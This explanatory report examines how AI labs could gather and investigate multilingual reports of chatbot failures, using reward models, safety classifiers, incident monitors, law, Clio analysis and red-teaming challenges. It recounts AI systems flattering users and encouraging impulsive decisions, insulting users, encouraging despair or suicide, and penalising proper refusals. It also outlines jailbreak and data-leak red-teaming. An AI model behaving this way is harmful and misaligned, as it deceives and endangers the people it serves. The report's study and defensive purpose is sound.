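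It could have happened, though. Developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Suppose English speakers approve of 70% of good English answers, while Croatian speakers, who are stricter, approve of 40% of equally good Croatian ones. Nearly every Croatian question in the data has a Croatian answer, so the reward model can't separate the effect of stricter raters from the effect of the answer's language.

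If the reward model attributes the approval gap to the users, it will predict 40% approval for any answer to a Croatian question, and training will not push the chatbot to switch languages. If it attributes the gap to the language, it will predict 70% approval for an English answer to the same question, and training will push the chatbot towards English. Croatian users would then lose answers in their own language because they had complained about the quality.

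OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related mistake, an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward. OpenAI still said the ratings were often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

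A thumbs-up is less reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a reward model on the "Love" reactions that people gave to Meta's chatbot and found that it sometimes penalised proper refusals, because people rarely gave refusals that reaction. The researchers added a separate safety reward to counter this. If that reward is weaker in Yoruba, it will correct the problem less well there, though the study did not test this.

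Ratings leave out most of what a user could have told the company. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that they mainly used the feedback features to comment on performance, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms and the comment box allowed them. The features also collect each person's opinion separately, which discourages users from discussing a fault together. Indian users worked out what Grok would do by watching one another's conversations, which a private feedback box doesn't let them do.

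Written feedback is more useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) introduced flaws into good answers and had models revise them with or without a user's comments. The comments helped the models fix more of the flaws, but an AI judge comparing whole answers preferred the revisions made without comments. A company that relied on the judge would have concluded that the comments didn't help.

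There is no evidence in any of the eight cases that ratings hid the failure. Facebook's readers may have rated the false death notice, but Meta has not published their ratings.

### Filters that read some languages badly

Developers also use automatic classifiers to find harmful conversations and posts. If these miss most of the harm in a language, the developer sees few alerts and may conclude that little harm occurs in that language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available systems in eleven languages. Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems.

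The hardest material was implicit hate, meaning statements that demean a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. For comparison, the researchers used harmless sentences that look similar, such as ones that quote hate in order to reject it. Native speakers had written or checked the sentences. These are the results for five of the languages and the two strongest systems, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard:

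| Language | Hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Hate missed, PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged, Qwen3Guard | Ranking score, Qwen3Guard | Native speakers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9% | 1% | 26% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| French | 12% | 5% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 19% | 3% | 31% | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 63% | 16% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77% | 40% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

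The ranking score is the chance that the system rates a random hateful sentence as more harmful than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The native speakers' score is the average of two shares: the share of hateful sentences they labelled correctly and the share of harmless ones they labelled correctly. French speakers scored low because they labelled more than half of the harmless sentences as hateful.

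Qwen3Guard did barely better than chance on romanised Hindi, while native speakers had little trouble with it. PolyGuard is weaker than it first appears, because it flagged at least 57% of the harmless sentences in every language, and its ranking score in Hindi was also 0.54. A keyword list did worst. Its Hindi words were in Devanagari, so it matched nothing and missed every hateful sentence. One would expect this failure, since people often type Hindi in Latin letters on their phones.

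Larger models did not fix the weak performance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Between the small and large versions of Qwen3Guard, the average ranking score in nine of the languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

A developer's statistics could therefore be misleading. If English and romanised Hindi each contained 1,000 statements like these, Qwen3Guard would raise about 914 alerts in English and 229 in Hindi, and someone reading the totals would think Hindi users had about a quarter as many problems as English users. Hindi users would also seem well treated by another measure, because the system flagged harmless text least often in Hindi.

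With only about 140 hateful sentences per language, the Hindi figure is uncertain by roughly seven points either way, far less than the gap to English. A bigger reservation is that developers built these models to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. The large companies also use their own classifiers, which may work better in Hindi.

Sabadin and colleagues also warn against reading too much into rankings of languages. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%, and a tester used 100 examples in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about nine percentage points on average by chance alone. With 400 examples each, the expected difference is still 4.6 points.

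Weak classifiers explain some of the eight cases much better than others. They could help explain why Grok's Hindi output got through, if xAI was filtering it at all. They explain little in Polish or French, where the same classifiers did nearly as well as in English. The researchers did not test Kannada or Russian.

### How public monitors choose their cases

When a company misses a report, an outside record of the failure could still warn others. The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm from AI systems. Its entry on GPT-4o's Chinese tokens contains only one report, an English article from MIT Technology Review, and might not exist without it. Readers can switch the site's menus to Japanese, but the article remains in English. The entry includes Cai's list and other Chinese speakers' posts only as the article describes them.

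The OECD's monitor collects reports more widely. Its entry for Grok's Hindi replies lists dozens of articles, the earliest dated 15 March 2025, the day of the exchange. The first thirty all have English headlines, and most come from Indian outlets. India has a large English-language press that follows X closely, so the insult reached the monitor without anyone there having to read Hindi. The same abuse in Khmer would have reached it only if a Khmer newspaper had reported the abuse and the monitor collected that newspaper's articles.

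The OECD does not say in the entry which languages its monitor covers. The monitor does collect reports from outside English-speaking countries, since its entry on Grok's July failure includes eight from the Polish press. Neither entry shows whether the monitor would have picked up a story that appeared only in Hindi or Turkish.

AI also writes the monitor's labels, which are inconsistent. The OECD classed the *Hindustan Times* article of 15 March as background information, on the grounds that it described no harm, but classed the *Indian Express* article of 16 March, about the same insult, as an incident that had harmed people. Counts of incidents by language from such a database therefore partly reflect how each reporter phrased the story.

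In Grok's case, at least, the coverage was prompt and xAI could have read about the abuse in several Indian newspapers, but a public entry doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### What the law requires

xAI (2025) states that its safety framework complies with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 that law has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report such incidents, so a user can in principle go to the state directly.

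Few users will have anything to report that qualifies under the law, and none of the eight cases comes close. The law covers injuries or deaths resulting from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

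The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system causes directly or indirectly, as well as a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A death like Pierre's could qualify as a serious incident today if investigators established the chatbot's part in it, though GPT-J, the model behind Eliza, was far too small for this reporting duty to apply. Viktoria's case would depend on whether ChatGPT had seriously harmed her health.

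The AI Act lets people complain to a national authority that a company has broken the law, but it puts the duty to report an incident on the company. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* is a form for requesting documentation about models or complaining about copyright. It directs people with a security incident to another procedure and has no option for reporting a dangerous answer. If Svitlana's complaint had stalled with the support team, the people responsible for the reports required by law might never have seen it.

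### The developers' side

A company with a billion users can't read everything they send. If one user in 10,000 filed a report each week, the company would receive 100,000 reports a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 8,300 hours, which is full-time work for more than 200 people, and none of the reports would have been investigated yet. Most would concern answers that were merely wrong or annoying.

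Some reports are also false. Anthropic may close AI-written bounty submissions about faults that don't exist, and asks for a working demonstration. After a warning, it can also stop processing notices from users who frequently send "manifestly unfounded" ones. This protects staff from bulk complaints, but it depends on reviewers recognising which complaints are unfounded. A reviewer who saw only a machine translation of a caste insult could easily mistake a valid complaint for an unfounded one.

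Sometimes users report a problem that the company already knows about. During the winter of 2025–26, ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, and users collected examples such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins". According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), OpenAI had noticed the trend in November and traced it to training in which playful answers scored well. OpenAI explained this publicly in April, so anyone who reported the habit in February had no way of knowing that the company was already aware of it. Google's older rules for reporting abuse of its products, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, offer no reward for issues the company already knows about.

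A company can know about a fault, however, without taking it seriously. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release, but the company released it anyway. Complaints from users might have changed that decision even if they revealed nothing new. The same may be true of Bing, if Microsoft's engineers were already working on its hostile replies when Gupta wrote.

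Duplicate reports are also a nuisance, but they have some value. Anthropic and xAI reward only the first valid report of a fault, which makes sense for a security hole because a second report adds little. But when a chatbot insults people, later complaints show that the problem is continuing and may show that it has spread to another language.

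## Gathering reports in many languages

A developer can learn that a fault has spread to another language only if it hears from people who use that language, and no single channel would have brought in all the failures described so far. Gupta and Svitlana wrote to the company, Toka's exchange with Grok was public, and Pierre told nobody. A lab can combine four sources:

| Source | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Main cost |
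|---|---|---|---|
| Reports made in the product | Faults the user recognises, such as Bing's insults | Faults the user trusts or enjoys | Staff who read the languages |
| Paid local partners | Errors that take local knowledge, such as bad advice in Hausa about toxic products | Communities the partners don't belong to | Wages and protection |
| Public forums | Faults people share, such as Grok's Hindi | Private conversations and closed groups | Daily reading in each language |
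| Automated analysis of conversations | Patterns nobody reports, such as replies that encourage despair | Rare faults, and languages the analysing model reads badly | Privacy review |

### Reports in the user's own language

A report button inside the product takes the least work of these, because the software already has the model's name, the time and the conversation. It should open in the language the person was just using, which may differ from the language of the menus or the country. It should also accept voice messages, since many people who speak Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin every day seldom write it.

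Companies can evidently ask for users' views in many languages. In one week of December 2025, an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 Claude users in 70 languages and 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer asked about their hopes and fears for AI, not about faults. A similar interviewer could ask someone reporting a bad answer which word is wrong and what the answer should have been.

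However, the interviewer would have the same weaknesses as the model behind it. A model that misunderstands Khmer will probably misunderstand a complaint about this in Khmer. The form also needs a way to reach a human, because a person whom a chatbot has just encouraged to die should not have to explain this to another chatbot.

Reports of harm also need stricter privacy terms than a survey does. Anthropic may share its interview data with outside researchers or journalists if participants' choices during the session allow it. Someone in Viktoria's position might agree only to an investigation of her conversation, so the form should ask about each use separately.

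### What a usable report contains

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report for AI flaws in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They borrowed the idea from software security, where a good report lets a stranger reproduce the problem. Their form asks for the system and its version, when the flaw appeared, what happened, which policy it breaks and whom it could affect, among other things. For failures in many languages, the cases suggest these fields:

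| Field | Who fills it in | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and output | Software | A translation can hide the fault |
| Language and script | Software, corrected by the user | Software may take Hindi in Latin letters for English |
| What is wrong, in the user's words | User | A reader of Kannada could say who had really died |
| Model, app, date and time | Software | Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which model insulted Gupta |
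| Full conversation | User decides how much to send | Bing's hostility built up over many turns |
| Harm, and whether anyone is in danger now | User | A suicidal user can't wait weeks for a review |
| Country | User, if willing | Viktoria needed help in Russian, but in Poland |
| Safe way to reply | User | Other people may read the user's phone or email |

The report form need only require the output and the user's explanation. A long form would put off people in distress, and a lab can ask for other details later if it has a way to reply.

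The full conversation is the most useful part of a report for investigators, but it is also the riskiest for the user to share because it may contain a diagnosis, an employer's secrets or a friend's name. The form should let people send a single reply, a selected part of the conversation or all of it, and let them remove names before sending. It should also explain that a short excerpt may not be enough to reproduce the fault.

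The report may come from a relative. If the user is a living adult, the lab should ask the user before opening anything the relative did not send. The lab also needs a procedure for families who, unlike Pierre's, have no copies of the conversations.

A reply can also harm the user if others in the household see a notification about a "self-harm report" on a shared phone. A reference number that the user can look up later, without giving a name or an email address, avoids this.

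Longpre and colleagues also want developers to offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish or sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Documenting a jailbreak properly requires repeating it, and testers who do so may break the company's terms of use and lose their accounts. Because many flaws affect more than one company's models, the researchers want shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone concerned. The Nigerian raters' findings, for example, involved models from five or more developers.

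A company's safe harbour binds only the company. It wouldn't protect an Indian user from the police, or a Turkish user from prosecution for forwarding Grok's insults about the president. The company can reduce this risk by storing names apart from reports and deleting the names when it closes the case. It should also tell people beforehand that a court may be able to demand whatever the company still holds.

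### Paying local partners

Some people who would never write to an American company may complain to a local radio station, a digital rights group or a university department. A lab can pay such organisations to collect complaints, check them with a native speaker and vouch for them. The organisations can also withhold a complainant's name when they pass the report to the lab.

Hiring two half-time people for each of 40 languages would cost a lab $1.6 million a year if each person cost $20,000. Wages differ widely between countries, and the lab would still need its own staff to act on the reports, but the sum is small for a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

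The lab should pay partners for their time rather than for each new fault, because confirming a known fault or establishing that an alarming screenshot is fake is also useful. Paying per fault would also tempt people to manufacture faults. The contract should also set a deadline for the lab to respond, so that partners don't wait months for answers as Meta's partners did.

Partners who depend on a lab's money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it let three research groups study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* explains that the company could review their work only for user privacy, material that could help people break its rules, confidential information and accuracy. The groups were otherwise free to publish results that embarrassed the company. Labs could give local partners the same right.

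Local partners may also face more danger than an anonymous user. An organisation in Ankara that sends a foreign company a file of insults to Erdoğan has an address and named employees. Where this is a risk, a lab could hire one partner inside the country and another among speakers abroad, who can handle the politically risky reports. People who left years ago may not know the newest slang, so they can't replace the local partner entirely.

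### Public forums and the SARS precedent

Gupta's thread, Cai's list of tokens, Toka's exchange and ytkingkhan's video were all public from the start. Someone at each company could have found them by searching in the right language. Public health agencies have monitored the news this way for early signs of disease since the 1990s.

Canada set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997 to scan news media for reports of outbreaks. According to *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*, the World Health Organization (WHO) verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries from July 1998 to August 2001. GPHIN had picked up 56% of them first, although it was reading mostly English sources, with some French. In 2004, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave a lower figure, crediting GPHIN with detecting about 40% of the roughly 200 outbreaks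 investigated each year.

GPHIN had added Chinese by the time severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2002 | The first case that investigators later identified falls ill |
| 27 November | GPHIN picks up a Chinese report of an outbreak and sends it to WHO |
| 5 and 11 December | WHO asks China for information |
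| 12 December | China replies with data on influenza |
| 21 January 2003 | GPHIN issues its first English report on the outbreak |
| 10 February | WHO's Beijing office receives an email describing more than 100 deaths |
| 11 February | China reports about 300 cases and five deaths |
| 12 March | WHO issues a global alert |

The Chinese report reached WHO with an English header, but nobody translated the full text, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *SARS in Canada*. Health Canada's own system, GPHIN, had found the report, but Health Canada officials learned of the disease in February, when everyone else did. Peterson (2008), in *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, explains that GPHIN could monitor Chinese sources but present information only in English and French. Analysts translated some titles and manually emailed the Chinese articles to users.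 The first English report came 55 days after the Chinese one.

The dates don't support the conclusion that a translation would have stopped the epidemic. WHO first questioned China eight days after GPHIN picked up the report, so the warning had been clear enough to prompt an inquiry. In *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004), Heymann and Rodier, who both worked at WHO, describe China's answer as reassuring. China reported that it had examined 23 influenza viruses, all but one of a common type, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. Influenza and SARS were probably both spreading in Guangdong at the time, so the answer could have been accurate about influenza while missing SARS.

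GAO blames WHO's later delay mainly on China, which at first did not provide information or invite WHO to help. The rules at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO needed a government's consent to investigate. Provincial officials had written a detailed report on the pneumonia in January, but China did not share it with WHO.

A translation might still have helped in December. According to slides from June 2003 (Heymann, 2003), the November report described a respiratory illness for which the government recommended isolating anyone with symptoms, an unusual precaution for seasonal influenza. If this recommendation appeared in the Chinese text but not in the English header, someone who read the whole article would have had reason to question China's answer.

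*Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* reports that GPHIN later covered nine languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and had people sorting the reports around the clock. Keeping one reader on duty at all hours takes 4.2 full-time jobs (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours per job). A lab would probably do better with daytime readers in many languages than with constant cover in a few.

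Those readers should translate the whole post, along with any replies that show whether other people have seen the same thing. They also need direct contact with someone who can test the model. WHO had to ask China what was happening in Guangdong, whereas Microsoft could test its own chatbot without anyone's permission.

People who post in public have not agreed to become part of a company's records. A lab should ask the author before quoting or naming them, especially where officials have threatened people over a chatbot's answers. It should not join closed family or political groups to look for faults. Partners who already belong to such groups can invite members to report faults.

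Forums are also easy to manipulate. Supporters of a politician could spread a fabricated screenshot from hundreds of accounts to pressure a lab into suppressing an answer they dislike. Asking for the original conversation will expose many fakes, but some honest people will have good reasons to refuse, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a fake.

### Finding patterns in conversations

A lab can also search for failures that nobody has reported. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses AI models to summarise large numbers of conversations so that people do not have to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

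1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Clio also records attributes such as the language.
2. The software turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones together.
3. Another model gives each group a title and a short description.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any whose description still contains private information.

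The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in several languages, with known topics. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was similarly high across languages. Real conversations may be messier, though, and the paper warns that the model can misread slang and sarcasm. It could therefore misread a complaint in romanised Hindi that is written entirely in slang.

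An analysis of real conversations using Clio showed that people using other languages discussed economic and social issues more often than English speakers did. Elder care, for example, was unusually common in Japanese and Chinese conversations. Anime and manga were also unusually common topics in non-English conversations. These results could help a lab choose what to test in each language, but they don't show whether Claude answered well.

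To find failures, the lab would have to ask Clio a different question, such as "Did the user object to the answer, and why?" It would also have to sample each language separately. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations is in Kannada and that a fault affects one in 2,000 of those. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 100 in Kannada and, on average,

100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05

with the fault. A sample of 100,000 Kannada conversations would contain about 50. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or roughly a dollar for each faulty one. Kannada would cost more than English because tokenizers split it into more pieces, but computing would still be a minor expense.

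Clio might still not show those 50 conversations, because it may not put them all in one group, and the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides faults affecting few people. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single extreme case. A conversation like Viktoria's could be placed in a large group about loneliness and go unnoticed.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Dropping the minimums makes small patterns easier to find, but a lab that used this setup to protect users from bad answers could end up searching for users who misbehave. A lab should keep the search for bad answers separate from enforcement, or people will have good reason to fear that complaining about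 an answer draws attention to their account.

Researchers can also use Clio to check the filters that are supposed to raise alerts. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71). Where they disagreed, the researchers could see what the classifiers missed, including many translations of sexually explicit text. Running this comparison for each language might reveal a filter that misses hate speech in romanised Hindi, unless the rating model misses it too.

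Grouping similar texts also helps detect coordinated abuse. Clio uncovered networks of accounts that sent Claude nearly identical requests. In one case, none of the requests looked suspicious on its own. A lab could look for copied fault reports the same way. But a hundred Turkish users who see the same insult will also write similar complaints, so the lab should try to reproduce the fault before dismissing the complaints as a campaign.

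#### Clio's successor

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. The three research groups that used it, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They studied how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. Anthropic's summary of their findings includes no comparisons between languages.

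The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, partly because Anthropic manually reviewed every group of conversations before sharing the results. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody is allowed to read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked well there failed on conversations with Claude. Translating a question into Kannada or interpreting a Kannada answer would add more chances for error, so a lab would need native speakers to check both, using conversations whose users had agreed to let them be read.

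In a more recent analysis, the tool measured a very rare behaviour. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, which would be about five conversations. But Anthropic knew what it was looking for, and an unknown fault at the same rate would be much easier to miss. The company published these results for the United States and did not break them down by language.

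The privacy protection is imperfect too. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a copy of Clio with invented patients and showed that an attacker could sometimes recover medical details from its summaries. The attack became less successful as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections. Outside auditors could not identify any users in the pilot's data, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

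The risk of identifying someone is greater in small language communities. "A nurse worried about her job" could describe thousands of English speakers, but only one person in a language with a few hundred users. Tamkin and colleagues recognise this danger and count information that identifies a village of 100 people as private. A lab that publishes results by language may have to combine the smallest languages or leave them out, even if its own investigators look at each one separately.

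### Testing across countries

Organised testing can begin before anyone has complained. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming challenge with the New York organisation Humane Intelligence. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for biased stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). No single organisation could cover so many languages and cultures, as IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* points out.

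The countries in the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge included China, South Korea, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), six people from Japanese universities, a national research centre, the country's AI safety institute and a professional association travelled to Singapore for three days of testing. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* reprints the separate instructions for the red teamers and for the annotators who judged the results, so another country could repeat the exercise.

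The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which was built in Singapore for South-East Asian languages. Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took only one prompt, so an ordinary user could plausibly encounter them without a long effort to provoke the model. The headline's 70% doesn't show whether the models did worse in regional languages than in English, because that depends on how many prompts the testers wrote in each. If they wrote 70% of their prompts in regional languages, the models did no worse in those languages.

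In IMDA's 2026 challenge, over 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to make AI applications leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English. The two challenges tested different things, so comparing their results doesn't show whether models improved in between.

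National AI safety institutes and other government bodies have also run a more uniform test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* gives the ten languages as Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both AI judges and people assessed the answers.

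The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI judges both varied with the language and the type of harm. The participants recommended adapting translations to the local culture and giving human annotators clearer instructions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI companies, cites the exercise in its warning about weaker safeguards outside English (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

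Using the same prompts in every language makes results easier to compare than in an open challenge, but it limits the test to problems its designers thought of. Singapore's red teamers could follow up a strange answer with their own questions. With users' permission, a lab could get some of both advantages by turning their reports into prompts for the next uniform test.

The joint exercise covered ten languages, including English, French and Mandarin, but still left large gaps. It did not cover Arabic, Hindi, Kannada, Russian or Zulu, the languages of the other early reports.

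## Sorting and investigating multilingual reports

Tests in ten languages leave most faults for users to find, and once their reports arrive, somebody has to decide which to read first. A lab could handle each report in this order:

1. Save the original prompt, answer and complaint exactly as they arrived.
2. Check whether anyone is in immediate danger.
3. Translate the report by machine, only to decide who should receive it.
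4. Have a native reviewer judge how serious the failure is.
5. Try to reproduce it in the reported language, in English and in related languages.
6. Group it with other reports that have the same cause.
7. Assign the fault to someone who can fix it, and retest after the fix.
8. Tell the person who complained what happened.

### The first hour

Investigators start with the original text because machine translation may turn a model's gibberish in Khmer into a sensible English answer, hiding the fault from an English-speaking engineer. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of repetitive habits in English and Chinese, recommends keeping originals beside translations and using raters who know both the language and the task.

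The exact time matters too. On 25 September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. A report from that week with only the model's name could be about either version.

If a user answers yes to "Is anyone in danger now?", the report should go straight to a person, without waiting for a translator or relying on a classifier. Some classifiers miss most of the hate speech in romanised Hindi and may be as bad at detecting despair. If nobody has tested the classifier in a language, a person should look at every report in that language, which is practical because there are usually few.

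The response to the Haiti earthquake of January 2010 suggests how quickly people can do this work. Haitians could text the number 4636 for help, and most wrote in Haitian Creole, which few of the American military responders could read. Volunteers who knew Creole or French translated the messages online, sorted them and worked out where the senders were. Robert Munro, who coordinated the translators, reported in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (2010) that they processed more than 40,000 messages in the first six weeks, or nearly a thousand a day. On average, responders received the English version ten minutes after the original message arrived. The volunteers also recognised local place names, slang and spellings that an outsider with a dictionary would have missed.

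A text message is much shorter than one of Viktoria's conversations with ChatGPT, and people volunteer more readily after an earthquake than to handle a company's complaints. Some messages may also have taken much longer than the ten-minute average. But given Munro's figures, it is hard to argue that an urgent report in a less-resourced language has to wait days for its first reader. The investigation will take longer, and the lab can say so in its first reply.

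### Judging and reproducing a failure

Machine translation is good enough to show that a report is in Kannada and concerns a medical answer. A reviewer who is a native Kannada speaker then reads the original report and decides how much harm the answer could do. The reviewer shouldn't know how many similar reports have come in, because a rare failure can be as dangerous as a common one.

Native speakers also make mistakes, as the French speakers did in the classifier tests. Serious or disputed reports need a second reader, and some need an expert. For example, a Swahili speaker can tell that an answer about a medicine is fluent without knowing whether the dose is safe.

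To reproduce the failure, fluent speakers should write an equivalent request in each comparison language, since a literal translation may lose whatever triggered it. The choice of languages depends on the suspected cause. If a model fails in Kannada, testers could try Telugu, which has similar grammar, and Hindi, which is also widely used in India but belongs to another language family. An unrelated language with equally little training text would help show whether the shortage of text caused the failure.

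| Reported language | English | Comparison languages | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fail | The model's general behaviour, or the instructions the product gives it |
| Fails | Works | Fail | Safety training or filters that work mainly in English |
| Fails | Works | Work | The language's own vocabulary, training text or translation system |
| Works | Works | Work | A changed model, missing context or a false report |

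These patterns are only a starting point. The model might fail in every language, but for a different reason in each, and a recent update may have removed a fault that no longer appears.

The tester also needs enough attempts. If a message draws a bad reply once in 20 tries, then 59 tries give a chance of

1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 95%

of seeing it at least once. A lab that tries five times in Swahili and 59 times in English will tend to find that English has more faults.

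### Whisper's invented subtitle credits

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, and it transcribes 99 languages. When a recording contains silence or music, it often writes a sentence that nobody said. Users of different languages reported quite different sentences:

| Language | What Whisper wrote | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | ترجمة نانسي قنقر | Translation by Nancy Qanqar |
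| German | Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017 | Subtitling by ZDF for funk, 2017 |
| Czech | Titulky vytvořil JohnyX | Subtitles made by JohnyX |
| Italian | Sottotitoli e revisione a cura di QTSS | Subtitles and revision by QTSS |
| French | Sous-titres réalisés par la communauté d'Amara.org | Subtitles made by the Amara.org community |
| Romanian | nu uitati sa da-ti like si subscribe | Don't forget to like and subscribe |
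| Welsh | Diolch yn fawr iawn am wylio'r fideo | Thank you very much for watching the video |

*The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes the Arabic, German and Romanian lines from a discussion on Whisper's GitHub page. (ZDF is a German public broadcaster and funk is an online service for young people.) The Czech line comes from a Hacker News conversation about the same discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. The Italian, French and Welsh lines appear in *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum. A French speaker reported the Amara credit again in a thread with a Spanish title, *Subtítulos creados por Amara.org*.

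The Italian credit filled 288 captions in a row in one user's file. The first person to offer advice told the user to contact Amara, since the forum was for OpenAI's products. The mistake was understandable, because Amara is a real subtitling service and the user had not mentioned Whisper. Even an accurate translation can send such a report to the wrong place, because a report quoting "Subtitles made by the Amara.org community" looks like a complaint about Amara in any language.

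A participant in the GitHub discussion suggested a common cause. Whisper learned partly from online videos and their subtitles. Subtitlers often add their names at the end, while the video shows its credits over music or silence, so the model learned to write a credit when there is no speech. The wording then depends on who subtitled the videos in each language. OpenAI's 680,000 hours of training audio included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, an average of about 1,200 hours per language. With so little audio, one prolific subtitler's credits could easily accompany much of the silence in a language's training data.

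This explanation also fits requests to subscribe, which commonly come at the end of a video. GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* describes a 2011 Ethiopian television broadcast in Amharic that had nothing to do with the web, yet Whisper repeatedly added YouTube-style endings to the transcript.

If a lab sorted these reports by language, seven teams would each investigate the name Nancy Qanqar as a separate small oddity. Sorting by exact wording would be worse. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) merged four public collections into a list of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. Of the 39,476 entries considered for a later experiment, 90% had been observed only once. Most of those were uninteresting fragments, but a system that matched identical complaints would have treated each as a separate fault.

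An engineer who knows none of the languages can test the shared cause by playing Whisper a recording of an empty room. Zolkepli found that the large-v3 version of the model wrote words for 62% of 42 such clips and 97% of 600 music clips. These results confirm that a lack of speech sets off the fault. They don't prove that the model learned this behavior from subtitles, though the text of the credits is better evidence for that.

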